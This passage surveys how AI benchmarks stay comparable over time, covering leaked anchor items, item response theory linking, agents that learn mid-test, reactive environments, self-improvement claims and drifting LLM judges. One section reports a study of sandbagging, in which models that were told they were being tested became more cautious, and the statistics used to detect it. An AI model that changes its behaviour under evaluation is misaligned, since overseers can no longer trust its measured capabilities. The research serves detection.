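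Knowledge of science may have carried over, or only familiarity with that kind of question. A different kind of test of the same ability can show which it was. New items of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because familiarity helps with them too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) makes this kind of check by comparing benchmarks with each other to look for scores that became inflated after one benchmark's release.

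### How large the gaps are in practice

Writing fresh items is expensive, so auditors often reword the old ones. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested how well this works. They took 200 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC, had each reworded twice without changing the answer, and compared five open models' scores on the old and new wording. The ten gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

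They then deliberately leaked items by training four small models on 100 of the GSM8K problems, keeping the other 100 as a control. They repeated the training four times for each model. Relative to the control, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen rewordings. An audit comparing the two wordings would detect only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (95% range 50% to 113%). For one model, StableLM 2, the leak raised accuracy slightly more on the new wording than on the old, so the difference found by an audit would have had the wrong sign.

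Training StableLM 2 on ARC questions and their correct answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original items and by 51 points on versions with a reworded question but the same answer options. A model that has memorised the right option can pick it out however the question is worded. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options as well, the gain was still 24 points.

These models had under two billion parameters, and the leak was deliberately concentrated, so the share may be different for large models that were trained on an item once among trillions of words. But the null result for the five open models is weak evidence about whether they had been trained on the items. Fresh anchor items should therefore have new numbers and new answers, as in GSM1k, a 2024 set of new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K,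 and others scored about the same.

A leak can also favour some policies over others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. Accuracy was up to 0.26 higher on those events. Cloud models led locally run models by 35.8% in general but by 8.9% on events after the cutoff. That is a large change, though some of it may have another cause, since scores also bunch together when questions are harder for every model.

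To interpret a gap between public and private items, we need to know how large it is when nothing has leaked. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) provides this baseline. Its 820 original problems were all private until the first leaderboard was complete. The developers then made 615 public, kept 205 private, and estimated the ability of 47 configurations (each a model at one level of thinking effort) separately from each part. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 logits and the 95th percentile was 0.45, on a leaderboard that spans about three logits.

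Patel and colleagues will now review any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. That threshold looks too low. Their published margins for the whole bank imply a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference, so the limit would be about 0.12 logits, and roughly half of the clean configurations would exceed it. The standard error is probably too small because the calculation counts five judges' scores of the same answer as separate evidence. A gap of 0.45 logits in favour of the public items, taken from the clean baseline, would be a safer trigger, although it would miss any leak that produced a smaller gap.

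### Looking for drift in the pattern of answers

Some researchers look for signs of leakage in the answers alone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with a four-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) · logistic(a(θ − b)).

Here c is the minimum chance of success in the three-parameter model, usually called the guessing parameter, and d is the highest success rate any policy can reach. If weak models have memorised an answer, they solve the item despite their low ability, which raises c. Zhou and colleagues found unusually high values of c for many items and interpreted them as a possible sign of contamination.

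This evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 models. Each item's four parameters rest on 12 right-or-wrong answers, and only four of the models were weak enough to help much in estimating the guessing parameter, c. The benchmarks with generally high values of c, such as ARC and MMLU, are multiple-choice, where lucky guesses are common. And if every model has memorised an item, the item just looks easy. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found little need for a guessing parameter. On eight safety benchmarks, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters never selected an item response model with more than two parameters per item. Most of those benchmarks ask for free-form replies, though, so guessing matters less there.

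Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in individual models instead, using results from 192 of them. They used a person-fit statistic, l_z, which measures how plausible a set of answers is for a test taker of the estimated ability. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the likelihood L(θ), which Fluid Benchmarking uses to estimate ability, then subtract the logarithm's expected value and divide by its standard deviation. A very negative l_z means an implausible pattern. For example, we expect a policy of ability 0 to solve an item of difficulty −2 and fail one of difficulty 2. The reverse is about 55 times less likely, and might mean that the policy had seen the hard item's answer.

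The experiment tested sandbagging, not leaked answers. In sandbagging, a model changes its behaviour because it is under evaluation. A system prompt told each model that this was a test and that it should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every request, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. At a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs confined to one category and 97% of the triggered ones, but only 35% of the runs in which the model became more cautious on every request.

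As when all the anchors leak together, a uniform change looks like a change in ability, here a median rise of 1.69 logits, and leaves a plausible pattern. Comparing each model's result on 40 items with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniform runs. That check relies on the model being the same as before, so for a new policy, a rise of 1.69 logits on the anchors could be a leak or an improvement.

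Such checks are more useful for links that rely on re-running old models, since a hosted model may have changed since it was first tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the answers of 16 hosted models on 500 items with stored answers, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models among them. They don't claim that such checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

### Secret anchors and repeated use

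The usual remedy is to keep the anchors private. This prevents most direct leakage, but outsiders can't inspect the items, so faulty ones may survive for years. Faulty items were the other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Establishing this took a year and a half, even though the tasks were public.

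A private test also becomes less effective with repeated use. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model repeated testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed set, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If it draws tasks at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by improving at everything it thinks might come up. But in the repeated game, the developer sees which tasks came up in each round, gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask, and can then specialise in that, even if no item appears twice.

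They prove a limit on the harm. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round from a universe of N possible tasks, then after t rounds the loss to society is at most

4B · kt / (kt + N),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, the guarantee is empty once kt passes a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 per round, that happens in the seventh round. With 10 per round it takes 34 rounds, but the noise in each score is 2.2 times as large. The theorem doesn't show that real developers will specialise this quickly, or at all. A developer who sees only a score, and not the tasks, would also learn more slowly.

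Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep changing the mix of tasks, adding more of whatever it has neglected. In their simulation, which used 400 MMLU-Pro questions over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the mix stayed the same, but peaked and then declined if the evaluator corrected it. This conflicts with the purpose of anchors, which have to keep the same mix from year to year. A benchmark can correct the mix only in its changing layer, but the anchors will then represent the rest of the test less and less well. If the maintainers correct the anchors too, part of any change in ability comes from the new mix.

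### Replacing, removing and cross-checking anchors

Maintainers can also replace anchors a few at a time, so that none stays in use for long. This works when items stay secure for a while before they leak, for example if answers take six months to reach training data and each anchor serves for only four. It doesn't help if anchors start getting easier as soon as they are in use. Suppose maintainers replace a quarter of the anchors each month, and every anchor becomes 0.1 logits easier in each month of use. Each monthly link relies on the three quarters that stay, all of which have become 0.1 logits easier since the previous month. New policies therefore get an undeserved 0.1 logits every month, or 1.2 in a year, the same as if nobody had replaced any anchors. Staggered replacement also requires a chain of links, whose random errors accumulate.

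Replacements may also be worse than the originals. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, then audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Maintainers can avoid a chain of yearly links by keeping a large sealed reserve of anchors. At the start, they calibrate the whole reserve by running open models on their own computers, so that no developer sees the items. Each year they open one batch, use it to link the new policies directly to the original scale, and then publish it. But they have to write every item in advance. GIM's problems took about 11 person-hours each, so ten yearly batches of 40 would take about 4,400 hours. The later batches must also be hard enough for policies that don't exist yet, and today's open models may solve too few of those items to calibrate them.

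Removing anchors that no longer fit takes less work, and the Duolingo test does it automatically. But this requires most of the anchors to be sound, and it can remove real progress from the results. Suppose three of ten anchors require a skill that new policies have just learned. Those three become much easier than the rest, the screen discards them as drifted, and the link leaves the new skill out of the measured gain. Someone should read the suspect anchors and test new parallel items before removing any. *Differential Item Functioning* also warns that a screening procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors that is still wrong, and that margins of error are too small if they ignore that the same answers were used to choose the anchors.

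If all the items in a set might drift together, the best protection is a second set with a different history. A benchmark might have one public set, one private set in regular use and one that stays sealed except for a yearly check, all written to the same specification. If new policies gain 1.0 logits on the public set and 0.6 on the other two, the public answers have probably leaked. If only the sealed set shows a smaller gain, regular use has probably compromised the private set.

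Splitting the anchors into separate sets makes each link less precise. In the earlier example, nine anchors gave a link with a standard error of 0.10 logits, and a single set of 27 would reduce it to about 0.06. If maintainers split the 27 into three sets of nine, the difference between two sets has a standard error of 0.14, so a leak that shifts one set's link by less than about 0.3 logits could go unnoticed. Agreement between the sets is reassuring only if they could not have leaked together, as they might if all the tasks came from the same public code repositories.

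## Whether one ability scale holds for systems that differ or keep learning

Even anchors that have never leaked can mislead, because the links described so far assume that one number describes a policy. That assumption fails when a policy improves at some skills but not others, or when it is still learning during the test.

### A policy that improves only at coding

In the earlier example with Python and Go, anchors in proportion to the test's content gave about the right average gain. That rule is no longer enough when the content itself changes. Suppose last year's form was half coding and half reading comprehension, and this year's is 80% coding. A new policy is one logit better than the old one at coding and no better at reading. If the anchors' difficulties are close to the policies' abilities, the linked gain is roughly the share of anchors that test coding:

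| Coding share of the anchors | Linked gain | How the new tasks appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 logits | 0.6 logits easier than they are |
| 50% | 0.5 logits | 0.3 logits easier |
| 80% | 0.8 logits | about right |
| 100% | 1.0 logits | 0.2 logits harder |

Each row gives the correct average gain for some mix of tasks, but the second row is the correct one for the old form and the third is correct for the new form.

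The mix of anchors can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose a second new policy gained 0.6 logits at both skills. It would lead the coding specialist 0.6 to 0.5 if half the anchors tested coding, but trail 0.6 to 0.8 if 80% did.

Maintainers can check for this problem without a more complex model by comparing predicted and actual results for each kind of anchor. If the link puts the specialist at 0.5, its predicted success rate is about 62% on anchors that the old policy solved half the time, but it actually solves 73% of the coding anchors and 50% of the reading ones. With 50 anchors of each kind, the standard error of that 23-point difference is about 9 points, so the comparison would probably reveal the specialisation.

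In a multidimensional model with two abilities, the chance of success is

P(correct) = logistic(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)),

where θ₁ might be coding and θ₂ reading, and the weights k₁ and k₂ say how much the item draws on each. In this formula, enough of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. The assumption seems doubtful for a task in which an agent must understand a specification and then write the program, since excellent reading won't rescue an agent that can't code.

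More abilities also make linking harder. With one ability, linking requires estimating two numbers, the stretch A and the shift B. With D abilities, A becomes a D-by-D table, because each ability in one calibration can be a mix of all the abilities in the other, and B becomes a list of D numbers. That makes six unknowns for two abilities and 12 for three, and the anchors must cover every ability well enough to estimate all the unknowns. Three separate one-dimensional scales need only six numbers in total, but someone has to decide in advance which scale each item belongs to.

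### Evidence for and against a single scale

For Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues kept a separate scale for each benchmark, partly because a joint scale hid a real decline. The model Amber-6.7B gets worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as its pretraining goes on. But its estimated ability rose when they tested it on TruthfulQA using the joint scale. The joint fit had in effect given more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which were poor measures of truthfulness. The researchers also fitted models with two to five abilities to each benchmark separately, but the fit did not improve consistently.

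Epoch AI's scale uses a single number for capability across many benchmarks, and it predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variance on average. But its errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography test based on images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things, and they acknowledge that a single capability number is a simplification. If a new coding benchmark were linked to an old benchmark mostly through Claude models' scores, it would look easier than it is for other models.

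Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) make the best case for several abilities in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on all 109,564 items in WILD, a new dataset of 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each tested model one general ability that affects all items, plus a few narrower ones. In each trial, they calibrated the items on 55 models and treated the other ten as new. They chose items adaptively for each new model, then predicted its score on 112 tasks it had not attempted.

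After 16 items, the multidimensional model's average error was under 7 percentage points. A one-dimensional model with its own adaptive item selection did about as well, predicting results better on SQuAD, a reading test, and worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. After 128 items, the multidimensional model had the smaller error on every task.

This conflicts with Fluid Benchmarking less than it seems to. When Krumdick and colleagues predicted results within a single benchmark, the models with several abilities and with one ability had nearly the same error, at 5.46 and 5.39 points after 16 items and 3.38 and 3.41 after 128. Using several abilities helped when they predicted results on some benchmarks from results on others. So one number may be enough for a benchmark with narrow content, but a broad one probably needs several scales or several abilities.

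The 112 tasks were new only to the ten held-out models. The 55 calibration models had already attempted them, so the item parameters were known. A maintainer who has just written new tasks doesn't have parameters for them, and the WILD result doesn't show that a multidimensional link would work in that case. The 112 tasks were also mostly short, with clear answers, and long agent tasks may draw on abilities that such tasks don't measure.

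Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in WILD, but this does not settle whether one scale is enough. Their models ranged from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and differences that big affect nearly every task. General ability varies much less among the few policies near the frontier, which are the ones people most want to compare, so specialisation should account for more of the differences between them.

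Sometimes a poor fit comes from the items' difficulty instead. In the MMLU data, Takayama and Shimizu found that the largest component explained 64% of the variance in high-school psychology and was almost 13 times the size of the next. In high-school mathematics it explained 21% and was less than twice the size of the next. Mathematics may involve several abilities, but the questions were also very hard for these models, and 121 of the 270 had an estimated discrimination of zero. If most models were more or less guessing, their answers would have little in common however many abilities the questions tested.

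### Few models and very large banks

Deciding whether to model one ability or several takes a lot of data, and AI benchmarks have few models relative to their items. WILD has nearly 1,700 items for every model, whereas school tests have many test takers and few items. Takayama and Shimizu cite a 2026 simulation study by Jiang and colleagues, *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?*, which identifies two threats to reliable estimates. One is this imbalance, and the other is that models' abilities don't follow the bell-shaped distribution that many calibration methods assume.

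The multidimensional model for WILD estimated at least four numbers per item from 55 right-or-wrong answers. It still predicted well, probably because it pulled uncertain estimates towards those of a simpler one-ability model, and because errors on individual items partly cancel in a task's average. A link through 20 anchors uses far fewer items, so these errors would cancel less.

More informative answers can partly make up for a shortage of models. Some systems reveal the probability they gave to the correct option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 ordinary ones improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 ordinary ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a much stronger result from another simulation, with nearly perfect estimates of difficulty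 in the one-parameter model from only two test takers.

That result depends on two strong conditions. First, the simulation supplied each chance of success with a typical error of 0.01. Measuring a 50% chance that precisely would take about 2,500 attempts at each item. Second, the simulation generated its data from the one-parameter model, in which an item is equally hard for every policy of the same ability. If that were true of real systems, two systems would be enough. But if one of the two is a coding specialist, more precise measurements only improve the estimate of how hard the items are for that pair.

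### Policies that learn during the test

An agent that keeps notes or updates its skills can change between items, so its success rate on an item can depend on which items came before it. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving an easy item and a 20% chance of solving a related hard one, but solving the easy one first teaches it a method that raises its chance on the hard one to 50%. It then solves the hard item with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 44% if the easy item comes first, and 20% if the hard item comes first.

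The answers also stop being locally independent. With the easy item first, the agent solves both items 40% of the time, but multiplying the separate rates gives 0.8 × 0.44, or about 35%. We estimate θ from a likelihood that multiplies probabilities in the same way, which assumes that θ stays the same throughout.

The order of items can also distort a link. Suppose an agent gains 0.01 logits from each item it attempts, and a form has 50 new tasks followed by 50 anchors. The agent averages about 0.25 logits above its starting ability on the new tasks and 0.75 above it on the anchors, so a link through the anchors makes the new tasks look half a logit too hard. If the anchors come first, the new tasks look half a logit too easy. Shuffling the items removes this bias on average, but the estimated ability depends on the length of the test, because the agent gains twice as much from 200 items as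 from 100. An adaptive test can't simply shuffle its items, since it tends to give a successful agent harder items later, when the agent has also had more practice.

The remedy is to freeze the policy for each session. The evaluator saves the agent's weights, prompts, tools and memory, starts every item from that saved copy, and discards whatever the copy learned. The agent can still learn within a task, if it is designed to, but nothing carries over to the next item. θ then has a definite meaning again, the ability of the policy at the time of the snapshot, and anchors can measure the gain between two snapshots. Freezing also stops the agent from remembering the anchors, provided that no logs from the session reach its later training.

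In January 2026, the developer jbarnes850 proposed in *Rethinking Evaluation for Agents That Never Stop Learning* a benchmark that keeps generating new tasks at the edge of what the agent can do, and uses anchor items and item response theory to keep scores comparable. jbarnes850 regards Fluid Benchmarking as evidence that this is feasible for static models, but leaves open whether linking still works when the agent keeps changing. The design freezes the agent during each evaluation and measures how fast it learns from one session to the next.

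With that design, change between sessions need not be a problem. Fluid Benchmarking followed models through pretraining, when they change a great deal, and treated every checkpoint as a separate policy. It is harder to compare scores if learning changes the agent's profile of skills. An agent deployed in one company may become much better at that company's tasks and slightly worse at everything else. Its measured gain then depends again on the mix of anchor items, even though each snapshot is well defined.

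In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen snapshots of agents that trade in simulated markets. The base model and tools stayed the same while each agent's memories and skills changed. Each agent had five opportunities to learn, and the evaluators tested a read-only copy on separate episodes before the first opportunity and after each one. They also ran a version that never learned, and tested the learning agent with its memory switched off to see whether any gain depended on what it had stored.

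The order of the learning tasks is part of the design. In some sequences, all five tasks come from one type of market. In others, two tasks from one type of market come before three unrelated ones, to test whether the agent forgets. In a third kind, the market's rule changes after the third task. The table shows three of the methods. The first two columns give each method's lead over the agent that never learns, and the last shows how much more the method improves than that agent under a changed rule. All values are in the benchmark's score units.

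| Method | Similar new episodes | Episodes with a larger shift | After two tasks under a changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +0.28 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.41 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | +0.72 |

The method that gained most under the changed rule did worst on similar new episodes, so a single score for "learning" would depend on the weight given to each column. Lin and colleagues don't think any of the methods reliably adapts to changed rules, so the last column is best read with caution. Averages also hid some severe forgetting. After the unrelated tasks, SkillOpt lost an average of 0.5 more than the agent that never learned, but 5.2 more in the worst tenth of cases.

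### When the environment responds to the policy

Freezing the policy doesn't make scores comparable if the test reacts to it. A driving agent that changes lanes alters what the cars around it do, and a negotiating agent meets counterparts who learn its habits. Suppose an old negotiator wins 60% of its deals and a new one wins 70% against the same buyers. If the buyers then adapt to the new one and it wins only 55%, its 10-point gain becomes a 5-point loss with the buyers it will actually face.

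Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term "improvement fidelity" for how well gains on a cheap evaluation match gains after deployment. They count each policy's real value in the environment that it brings about. Let e(π) be the cheap evaluation's error for policy π, meaning the value it assigns minus the real one. The error in a measured gain is then

e(new policy) − e(old policy).

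If each policy's score is off by at most ε, the measured gain is off by at most 2ε. For example, if every score is within 3 points of the real value, a measured gain of 8 points means a real gain of between 2 and 14, and a measured gain of 5 means a real gain of between −1 and 11. The error reaches 2ε only when the two scores are off by ε in opposite directions. If the evaluation overrates both policies equally, the measured gain is correct.

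The bound requires a limit on the error for every policy, and a small average error is not enough. Wang and colleagues prove this with an example of 100 policies whose real values rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. The evaluation gets every value right except those of two neighbours, which it swaps. Its average error is about 0.0002 and its rank correlation with the truth is above 0.9999. But if the improvement process always proposes replacing the better of those two neighbours with the worse, every proposed update looks like a gain of about 0.01 and is really a loss of about 0.01. The error in the gain is exactly 2ε here, so the bound can't be made tighter.

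No real system would propose the same bad swap forever. But a process that searches for high-scoring updates will tend to find policies that the evaluation scores too high, so its updates are not a random sample of policies. A benchmark that ranks the models on a leaderboard well may therefore poorly measure whether an agent's latest change to itself helped.

In simulations, the environment's response made a large difference. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, Wang and colleagues studied updates that the low-compute evaluation rated as improvements. Of these updates, 2.5% were harmful after opponents had adapted for one step, and 51.7% were harmful after eight steps. Across 90 decisions in two poker games and a multi-agent simulation, the update that the evaluation rated highest was not actually among the best options in 51.

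One proposal is to spend a limited budget of realistic tests on the updates where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulator with eight candidate updates and four tests, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the candidates to test were picked at random. The benefit was small in one of the poker games and unclear in the multi-agent simulation.

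In a benchmark with reactive tasks, holding the opponents fixed keeps the items the same, so anchors can work as usual. The result then describes progress against those opponents only. To find out whether the new policy is better in use, the maintainers also have to run each policy against opponents that have had time to adapt to it, and publish that comparison separately.

### A better improver or an easier starting point

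Some developers claim that their agent has not only improved but also become better at improving itself. Their evidence is usually that later rounds bring larger gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that both the improver (the procedure that proposes changes) and the state of the system it works on change between rounds.

They give an example with two starting states, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver at all gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the earlier improver ran on A and the later one on B, the full table looks like this:

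| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | +0.1, observed | +0.8, never run |
| Later improver | +0.1, never run | +0.8, observed |

The later improver appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good from either starting point. This is the same problem as testing the old policy only on old tasks and the new policy only on new ones. A and B have the same score, so neither matching the starting scores nor using a better ability scale would help. The error can also go the other way, because an improver may be getting better while its gains shrink as the system nears the benchmark's ceiling.

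Chen and colleagues prove that if each state is always paired with the same improver, no number of runs can separate the effect of the state from the effect of the improver. Separating them requires running the earlier and the later improver from identical starting systems, with the same budget, and testing the results on tasks that weren't used in development. They call this a swap test.

Chen and colleagues found 26 studies of recursive self-improvement that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran both improvers from the same start at a matched budget. The count of four could be slightly off, because deciding what qualified took some judgement and two independent codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of the cases checked.

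A common alternative is to compare a full run where the improver can change with one where it stays frozen. This shows whether letting it change was worthwhile overall, but the two runs soon reach different states, so it doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one. Even a swap test from one starting system applies only to that system. An improver that has learned to fix weak agents may do nothing for strong ones, so developers making a general claim need to repeat the test from several starting systems.

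## Telling a changed system from a changed judge

The comparisons so far depend on the same answer getting the same score whenever it is graded. This may not hold when the judge is a language model hosted by another company, which can update the model without notice. The benchmark's maintainers may also change the scoring prompt.

Keeping the questions fixed doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent answers the same 200 questions in March and in June, and its average score falls from 70 to 62. The agent wrote new answers in June, and a possibly different judge scored them, so either could explain the fall. But if the maintainers saved the March answers, they can have the June judge score them again:

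| | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 70 | 60 |
| June answers | not scored | 62 |

The March answers lost 10 points although their text was unchanged, so the judge has become stricter. By the June judge's standard, the agent has improved by 2 points.

Re-scoring shows that the judge changed, but not which version is more accurate. If people had given the March answers an average of 61, the June judge would be closer to the human ratings, at least on average. The anchors for a judge should therefore be frozen answers with human ratings.

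### How far updates move the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 hosted models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Change of judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
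| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse.

A newer judge isn't reliably better either. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, compared models' ratings of search results with human ratings. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% with one scoring prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% with another. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

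### A monitor with two alarms

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) proposes a way to tell a changed system from a changed judge while a product is running. The main monitor tracks new outputs, all of which are scored by a cheap judge. A stronger judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. The monitor raises an alarm when scores fall for any combination of topic and quality, such as helpfulness in creative writing.

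A second monitor tracks the strong judge using a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. At regular intervals, for instance after every fifth new output, the program picks one of these anchors at random and has the current judge score it again. It then compares the gap between the judge's score and the human rating with the average gap at the start.

The anchor monitor treats this comparison as a bet. Let y be the judge's score and h the human rating, both between 0 and 1. The program rescales the gap to g = (y − h + 1) / 2, which also lies between 0 and 1, and calls its starting average g₀. To look for a stricter judge, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

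1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. The program chooses λ from earlier anchors only, and limits it so that wealth can't go below zero. A separate bet with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge.

Suppose g₀ = 0.50, λ = 1, and the next four gaps are 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.40. The multipliers are then 1.10, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.10, so wealth after each anchor is 1.10, 1.05, 1.20 and 1.32. The second anchor was evidence against the judge having become stricter, and the other three were evidence for it.

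If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, as in a fair game, so the chance that a bet's wealth ever grows from 1 to 100 is at most 1%. Five qualities and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet's wealth reaches 100 gives a false alarm at most 10% of the time. If the judge has become stricter, wealth tends to grow. At 5% per anchor, it would reach 100 after about 95 anchors, or 475 new outputs.

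This guarantee is called "anytime-valid" because it holds even if someone checks the wealth after every anchor and stops as soon as it looks high. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate lacks this protection. Over 27 independent looks, it would give at least one false alarm 75% of the time.

The program combines the two alarms into a verdict. If neither goes off, the verdict is "none". If the main alarm goes off first, the program waits for a set number of further outputs. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off by the end of that wait, and "system" if it doesn't. An anchor alarm on its own also means "judge". With a wait of 300 outputs and a main alarm at output 600, an anchor alarm at 735 gives "judge", but one at 950 comes too late and the verdict is "system".

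### What the tests found

Yitao Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistants' answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, with any change starting at output 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The main setting used 200 anchors, re-scored one after every fifth output, and sent 30% of new outputs to the strong judge.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and gave slightly higher scores. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. In a separate comparison, the HelpSteer2 rate is 97%, apparently because two of the alarms came before the change. No run ended with the change attributed to the system, but the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off.

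A stricter scoring prompt for the same model was a harder test, because it lowers the scores of new outputs too. The table gives the number of runs with the verdict "judge":

| Waiting window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The paper's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its results table lists 120 runs. In half of all these runs the product had also got worse, and a verdict of "judge" still counted as correct. When only the judge had changed, the widest window gave the right verdict in 57 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 60 on TL;DR.

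The betting method did much better than ordinary monitoring. A rolling z-test, which Yitao Li describes as common practice, compares the average of recent gaps with the baseline after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, against 3% for the betting method on both. An older method, with its threshold tuned on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

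The method was less reliable at detecting a worse product. With the judge unchanged, it returned the verdict "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the runs it missed, the verdict was "none".

### Why the anchors must react faster

When a judge becomes stricter, both monitors move towards an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm first and the window closes before the anchors respond, a team may withdraw a product that has nothing wrong with it. In runs on HelpSteer2 with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, the anchors responded too late in 48 of 60 runs when there were only 50 of them, re-scored every 20 outputs. They typically took 420 outputs to respond, compared with 120 in the main setting.

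Improving the main monitor alone therefore makes wrong verdicts more likely. With the stricter prompt and a window of 50 outputs, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system rose from 7% to 33% when the main monitor sent 30% of outputs to the strong judge instead of 10%. A team can counter this by re-scoring anchors more often, at some cost, or by waiting longer, which only takes time. The main setting cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output.

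A benchmark with periodic releases can avoid this race by re-scoring all its anchors before each release. It can also compare each answer's new score directly with its old one, as in the paired comparisons on a fixed slice. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with at least 86% probability. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100. If an essay's change in score has a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest that Sunkavalli measured, the standard error of the mean change is 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100.

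### Can anything else move the anchors?

Yitao Li proves that a change in the product can't affect the anchors, because their scores depend only on the saved answers, the human ratings and the judge. This is true by construction, provided that "judge" means the whole scoring procedure. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, define a scorer by its rubric, the deployed model and its settings. The definition should also include the program that reads the judge's replies. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, so a change in formatting alone could have changed the results.

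Human standards can also change. If people come to expect shorter answers and the maintainers update the judge to match, its scores will differ from the old ratings and set off the alarm. The scoring has changed, but the updated judge now reflects what people want better than the old ratings do. If the anchor answers and their ratings leak into the judge's training data, the judge may appear accurate on those answers but be inaccurate on others.

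Steady anchors do not guarantee trustworthy comparisons. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three fixed judges assess patches (proposed code changes) from 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and compared their verdicts with the benchmark's tests. The judges accepted a larger share of the patches that failed the tests when the patches came from stronger agents. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent.

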